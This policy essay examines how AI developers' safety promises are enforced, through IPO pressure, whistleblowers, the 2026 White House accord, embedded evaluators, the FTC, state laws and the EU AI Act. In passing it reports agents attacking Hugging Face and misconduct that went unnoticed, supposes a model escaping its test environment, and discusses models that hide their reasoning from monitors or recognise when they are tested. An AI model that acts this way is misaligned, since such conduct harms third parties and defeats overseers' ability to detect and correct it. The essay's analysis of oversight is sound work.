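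Short delays appear affordable, by a rough calculation. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). If a new model would raise that income by a tenth, each day of delay would cost $9 million, and the six weeks by which Anthropic later postponed training its next model would cost about $380 million. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, based on figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The larger risk, which is hard to price, is that customers move to a rival during the delay and do not return.

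### What a share listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg.

If a company delays a product, public shareholders may punish it by selling their shares the same day. Anthropic's founders have partly protected themselves from this pressure by keeping control of the votes, which also protects them from anyone who thinks they are moving too fast. Large customers add pressure too. Anthropic's five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one of them to a rival with a newer model would be expensive.

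Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. As he reads it, the company will not slow down on its own, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up the development of better AI. A chief executive who later stopped that work would be departing from the plan investors relied on when they bought shares. Anthropic's August statement on the incidents is consistent with this reading, since it described the company's own pauses but called for a coordinated system to slow the whole industry.

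A listing can also give directors reasons to stop a dangerous model. A listed company that misleads investors about serious risks may have to compensate them, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face could cut its market value within hours. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's listing. The timing suited OpenAI, which was competing for the same investors, but there is no public evidence that it shortened any tests to meet that date.

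Employees' shares also matter. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, and they helped defeat the board by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, employees' votes can apparently help the founders overrule the trust without anyone threatening to resign. After the listing, those employees can also see every day what a delay does to their savings. Many may still put safety first, as some did in the summer of 2026, but the company's design does not make that easier.

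### Staff who objected

Employees usually learn of a safety problem before directors or the public do, but OpenAI long made it risky for them to speak. Until May 2024, employees who left risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists revealed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers. OpenAI had also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

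In July 2026, employees of several leading developers signed an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Anthropic confirmed that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. Signing was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and employers could agree with the letter without changing anything because the proposal was for a joint effort. But the letter showed executives that a slower pace would have support among the employees they had most reason to fear losing.

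Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, and he publicly warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Soon afterwards, Amodei and Altman both endorsed slowing the most advanced research, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Coxon's resignation may have contributed, but the two chief executives were also facing the public reaction to the attack.

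Other people left with less explanation. By August, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety work, according to Axios. Experienced researchers have many offers, so they may not have left over a disagreement. Even so, their departures weaken the company's ability to stop training or a release, because their replacements need time to gain enough authority to contradict an executive.

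The most disputed case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. They had opposed new designs in which models would write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring system checks this reasoning for signs of misconduct, so these designs could make it harder to tell when a model needs to be stopped. Balesni wrote a proposal asking companies not to build models whose reasoning humans could no longer read. He says OpenAI allowed him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

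On 1 September *The Information* reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he shared the worry about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt. A week later the company dismissed all three.

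OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details. The researchers deny passing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she reported the message she opened by mistake.

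A company can legitimately protect its designs, and outsiders cannot judge the dismissals without the evidence. But the line between permitted and forbidden contact seems to have been unclear. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the records. Korbak spoke to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, which the company had not approved.

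The dismissals may discourage others, whatever OpenAI's reason for them. The three wrote in an open letter that such terminations "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Korbak says former colleagues now fear talking to outside organisations and raising safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account in public. In October the three also wrote to OpenAI's board, urging it to work with external safety organisations. The directors have the formal power to require this, but they depend on staff to tell them when something is wrong.

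The law protects only some employees who report safety concerns. California's Senate Bill 53 covers employees of large developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Employees who take the same concern to a journalist or an independent researcher do not have this protection. Other staff rely on more general laws, which mainly cover reports of illegal conduct, and a company can break no law by building a model that is hard to monitor.

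Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on what staff may tell outside auditors. Anthropic did so in October when it gave METR researchers access similar to its employees'. It told staff to share information with them, but excluded some subjects, including the design of its models, which it said had a high risk of leaking. The dismissed OpenAI researchers had wanted outside scrutiny of model design more than of any other subject.

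## What outside enforcement adds to a voluntary commitment

Outside scrutiny changes a company's decision only if somebody can penalise the company for what the outsiders find. In the repeated game, a company in a crisis kept its promise only if the penalty for breaking it was certain and exceeded the company's normal income for a whole period. Auditors, regulators and courts can all penalise AI developers, though some can do little more than embarrass them, and a government that welcomes a launch may choose not to punish anyone.

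### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that prevent the models from hacking into other systems. Each also promised that an internal team would check that the controls work and that the company repairs any faults, and that an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls. Under the final promise, an independent board committee will receive everyone's reports and see that the company acts on them.

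Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it is not legally binding, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Outsiders would also struggle to prove a breach. If a model escaped from its test environment, the developer could still insist that its controls were "robust", because the accord does not define the word. None of the accord's four parts requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, either.

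Sanger (2026), writing in *Business Standard*, finds the new accord very similar to the 2023 commitments and doubts that this approach is still adequate after a summer in which companies discovered most of their agents' misconduct only afterwards. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told him that its drafters already knew voluntary promises would not be enough. Sanger says the new accord makes one advance, because companies will embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. In the text they signed, however, the companies promise only "independent assessments" by an outside auditor or evaluator, who might never work inside the company.

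The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a fuller case for the accord, arguing that companies can adapt such promises as the technology changes and that an auditor may find a faulty process before it harms anyone. If an accident happens anyway, the audits could help a court distinguish recklessness from bad luck. Cato thinks the accord may also have more force than its wording suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, could act against a company that publicly promised controls and did not build them. But Cato acknowledges that the accord doesn't bind a new developer that hasn't signed it, and that nobody knows whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution.

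David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the accord as far better than waiting years for an international agreement "that would probably never happen". This is a reasonable argument against relying on a treaty, but it does not show that the accord is better than a national law.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies accepted some on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet. Outsiders can check whether companies meet these dates, so a company without an auditor on 1 January will have visibly broken its word, though CNA reports no penalty for this. Meeting the dates would not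 show much restraint, because hiring an auditor costs far less than delaying a model.

The internal teams will be useful only if executives listen to them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If that is right, some staff could already see the problem but lacked the authority to make the company fix it.

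### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Two weeks before the signing, Amodei had proposed that developers give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators are more likely to discover a broken promise than anyone else outside the company. They could compare a test result with the decision that followed it, talk to staff who disagreed, and learn whether executives moved a threshold before or after they saw the score.

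The companies were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to one person familiar with the talks. Under the terms Anthropic gave it that month, METR can publicly dispute a redaction but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. METR wants all developers to allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff. Before Altman's pledge, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research review some of its safeguards, but that access was much narrower than the access he promised to match.

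Even generous access may not be enough for outside evaluators to oversee a developer. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that a large bank has whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Rost raises a problem that more staff would not solve, which is that even an overseer with full access to a model's weights and training records may misjudge a model that recognises when it is being tested.

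Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic also pays Accenture, already its business partner, to evaluate it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly when someone other than the factory chose and paid them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments beyond the free use of models, but the developers choose it as their evaluator.

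An evaluator can punish a breach only by publicizing it. The company can end the evaluator's access on its own, so a government that wants the evaluator removed does not have to waive any requirement.

### A standards body for the industry

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a common body in September that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. It can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and the SEC supervises it.

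FINRA has this power because the law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. But a developer could leave a voluntary AI body that threatened to fail its model. An insurer and a federal regulator backed the nuclear institute, and an AI body would need similar backing, for example from large customers that refused to buy untested models or from a law that made membership compulsory.

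Elon Musk suggested that the leading American companies and several Chinese ones test one another's models. Rivals have the skill to find flaws and a good reason to look for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and few companies would willingly show a competitor an unreleased product.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaigning organisation, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone cannot change a company's behaviour. In her view, they also need agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks to the right people, and rules that require the problems they find to be fixed. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would provide part of this by requiring developers to accept embedded evaluators.

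### When a broken promise counts as deception

American law already forbids companies to deceive their customers, and a safety promise can fall under that ban. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

If a developer advertises its chatbot with the sentence "We test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release" and then skips the test for one model, it has made a false statement about its product. The case is harder if the developer sincerely promised to pause training in future and later announced that it had changed its mind. If the promise appeared in a long policy that few customers read, the developer could also argue that it affected nobody's purchase, particularly as such promises mostly protect people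 who have never bought the product.

The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, so it can discover breaches that outsiders would not see. On 30 September, the day after the accord, it confirmed that it had been investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, since the summer. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. On 14 October the agency sent both companies formal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, a step first reported by Axios and then by CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency also wants marketing materials. A false claim in those would be the easiest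 to treat as deception. The agency has not announced that either company broke the law.

The FTC usually resolves a company's first deception case with an order rather than a fine, then fines the company if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. An AI developer that made a false safety claim could therefore lose little money at first but face years of supervision.

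The administration could prevent even that. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also on the White House's AI task force, which according to Engadget seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it. When the accord was signed, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse of AI, but he did not mention the FTC. The FTC sent its demands anyway, so the accord has not stopped the investigation, but the agency's leaders can still close the case or settle it cheaply.

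State attorneys general enforce similar laws and do not answer to the president. In mid-October eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. The suits against OpenAI concern alleged harm to ordinary users rather than catastrophic risks, and no court has ruled on them yet. But they show that states can sue over misleading safety claims without an AI-specific law.

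### Why companies may promise less

Enforcement makes developers more likely to keep their existing promises, but it also makes new promises more expensive. Suppose a developer is considering the commitment "We will delay any model that fails this test". It sees a 10% chance of eventually breaking the promise and expects a breach to cost $200 million in penalties, so the promise has an expected cost of $20 million. If the developer writes "we may delay" instead, it can hardly break its word, and the expected cost is close to zero. It will make the firm promise only if it expects more than $20 million in return, for instance from customers who trust it more.

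The result may be fewer but more believable promises. This is not necessarily a loss, since GovAI reasonably preferred honest statements to commitments that a company would abandon. But if its lawyers removed every firm sentence, a careful company would lose a way to distinguish itself. Cato hopes the FTC will enforce the accord, but the companies could likewise respond by making the next one vaguer. No public evidence shows that fear of the FTC has already changed a safety framework.

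Liability for harm avoids this problem, because a company that promises nothing can still be liable. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball, the suit relies on a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers. Neither the president nor an attorney general can drop a private lawsuit. But courts have little experience with software that acts on its own, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

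### Laws that make a company follow its own rules

A legislature can also require companies to disclose their safety commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes the company's own commitments legally binding. In the earlier virology example, the state's attorney general could sue the developer for releasing the model without filters when its score of 65% exceeded the developer's own limit of 60%.

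The company may still weaken the rule. Illinois has copied much of the Californian law in its Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), including essentially the same condition for changes. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The company could therefore raise its threshold from 60% to 80% if it expected the model to exceed the original limit, then release the model lawfully, provided that it published the change and its reasons in time. A public rewrite like Anthropic's in February would be lawful under such a rule. The law makes it harder for a company to change its commitments quietly, but the company still decides how much danger is acceptable.

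Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a developer's safety framework, unless they are made in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer might break this rule if it cited new research as the reason for changing its framework when its emails mentioned only a rival's launch date.

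Attorneys general depend on companies' incident reports and on employees who come forward to discover most breaches. Wilson Sonsini notes that protected employees in California can sue an employer that retaliates against them. Illinois goes further than California's original law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework. The law limits the auditor's financial ties, so it is doubtful whether a firm that also sold the developer's products would qualify. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and a vague framework will be easy to satisfy.

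The European Union regulates the models more directly. Its AI Act has placed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, they write their own framework, with their own risk thresholds, and send it and any changes to the Commission's AI Office. The rules are therefore partly the developers' own work here too, but the Commission does not have to accept a company's view of what is safe. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal.

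### The largest fines and the price of a delay

| Means of enforcement | Who would find a breach | Who could punish it | Largest penalty | Who could let the company off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's own team and auditor | Nobody under the accord itself | None | The administration, by ignoring the breach |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator | The public and customers | Damage to reputation | The company, by ending access |
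| Federal consumer law | The FTC, which can demand documents | The FTC and federal courts | Billions of dollars, but usually only after an earlier order | The FTC's leaders |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Employees, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, auditors | State attorneys general | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeated ones in New York and Illinois | The attorney general, or Congress by overriding the law |
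| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | The Commission |

The state penalties are tiny compared with the largest developers' income. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, or $1 million roughly every 16 minutes and $3 million every 48 minutes. In the earlier calculation, delaying a model that would raise its income by a tenth would cost it $9 million a day. California's largest penalty for one violation, $1 million, would therefore be less than the cost of a three-hour delay. The attorney general would have to prove 380 separate violations for the penalties to match the $380 million that a six-week delay might cost.

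A European fine could come much closer to the cost of the six-week delay. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched its revenue in the first, it would earn about $32.6 billion for the year, and 3% of that is about $980 million. If the company were certain to be fined that much, the delay would cost less than the fine. If it expected only a one-in-three chance of paying, the expected fine would be about $330 million, slightly less than the cost of the delay.

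These sums leave out the effect of a public finding of a breach on customers and staff, which might easily cost the company more than a state fine. Steptoe lists loss of goodwill as a separate risk of breaking the Californian law. A breach could also strengthen a later lawsuit. But the fines alone would not deter a company that believed a launch was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the state laws work mainly by making breaches visible.

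### Attempts to override the states

A federal law could remove the state rules. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force must persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

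According to Duball, Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September 2026, and Trump opposed federal legislation. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. The deadlock leaves the state laws in place, but it also leaves the country without a national AI regulator like the nuclear regulator that forced the Peach Bottom reactors to close.

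The effect of an override would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal requirement to admit evaluators and repair the faults they find could be stronger than all three. A law that only repeated the accord would remove the duty to comply with a published framework and put nothing enforceable in its place. The European rules would survive either way, but Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

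### The price of making promises enforceable

Enforcement costs money, which burdens small companies most. The state laws try to limit this burden by reserving most duties for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, as Cooley (2026) explains for Illinois. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the revenue limit, but about 0.006% for Anthropic. A developer below the revenue limit pays nothing for the audit, though some lighter duties apply if it trains a model of that size.

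The difference still favours incumbents, which can also afford to help draft standards. Cato complains that smaller companies had no say in the White House accord, although it may one day shape the rules they have to follow. OpenAI's support for compulsory evaluators may be sincere, but it could also pay for them more easily than a new competitor could. A public fund for evaluators, financed by a levy that rose with revenue, would reduce this advantage and stop companies from paying their evaluators directly.

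Rigid rules are another concern because tests soon go out of date. California avoided prescribing tests in SB 53, after its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill. The law is flexible because it lets companies write the rules, so the state cannot easily insist on a test that none of them wants to run. A regulator that could update a short list of compulsory tests every few months would avoid both problems, but it would need experts whom the companies also want to hire.

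The greatest danger for a company that criticises the government may be selective enforcement. Cato warns that the accord sets no limits on what officials may do to a signatory they consider in breach, and recalls the export controls on Fable and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An agency with discretion over enforcement can overlook a friendly company's broken promise and pursue a critic over a trivial breach. Nothing public suggests that the FTC's investigation is retaliation, since it covers OpenAI as well as Anthropic and both had serious incidents to explain. State attorneys general may also have political motives, since most are elected. A company is safest from such motives when the law defines the breach, limits the penalty and requires the official to prove the case before an independent judge. A developer accused under SB 53 would have all these protections, none of which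 Anthropic had when it received Lutnick's letter.
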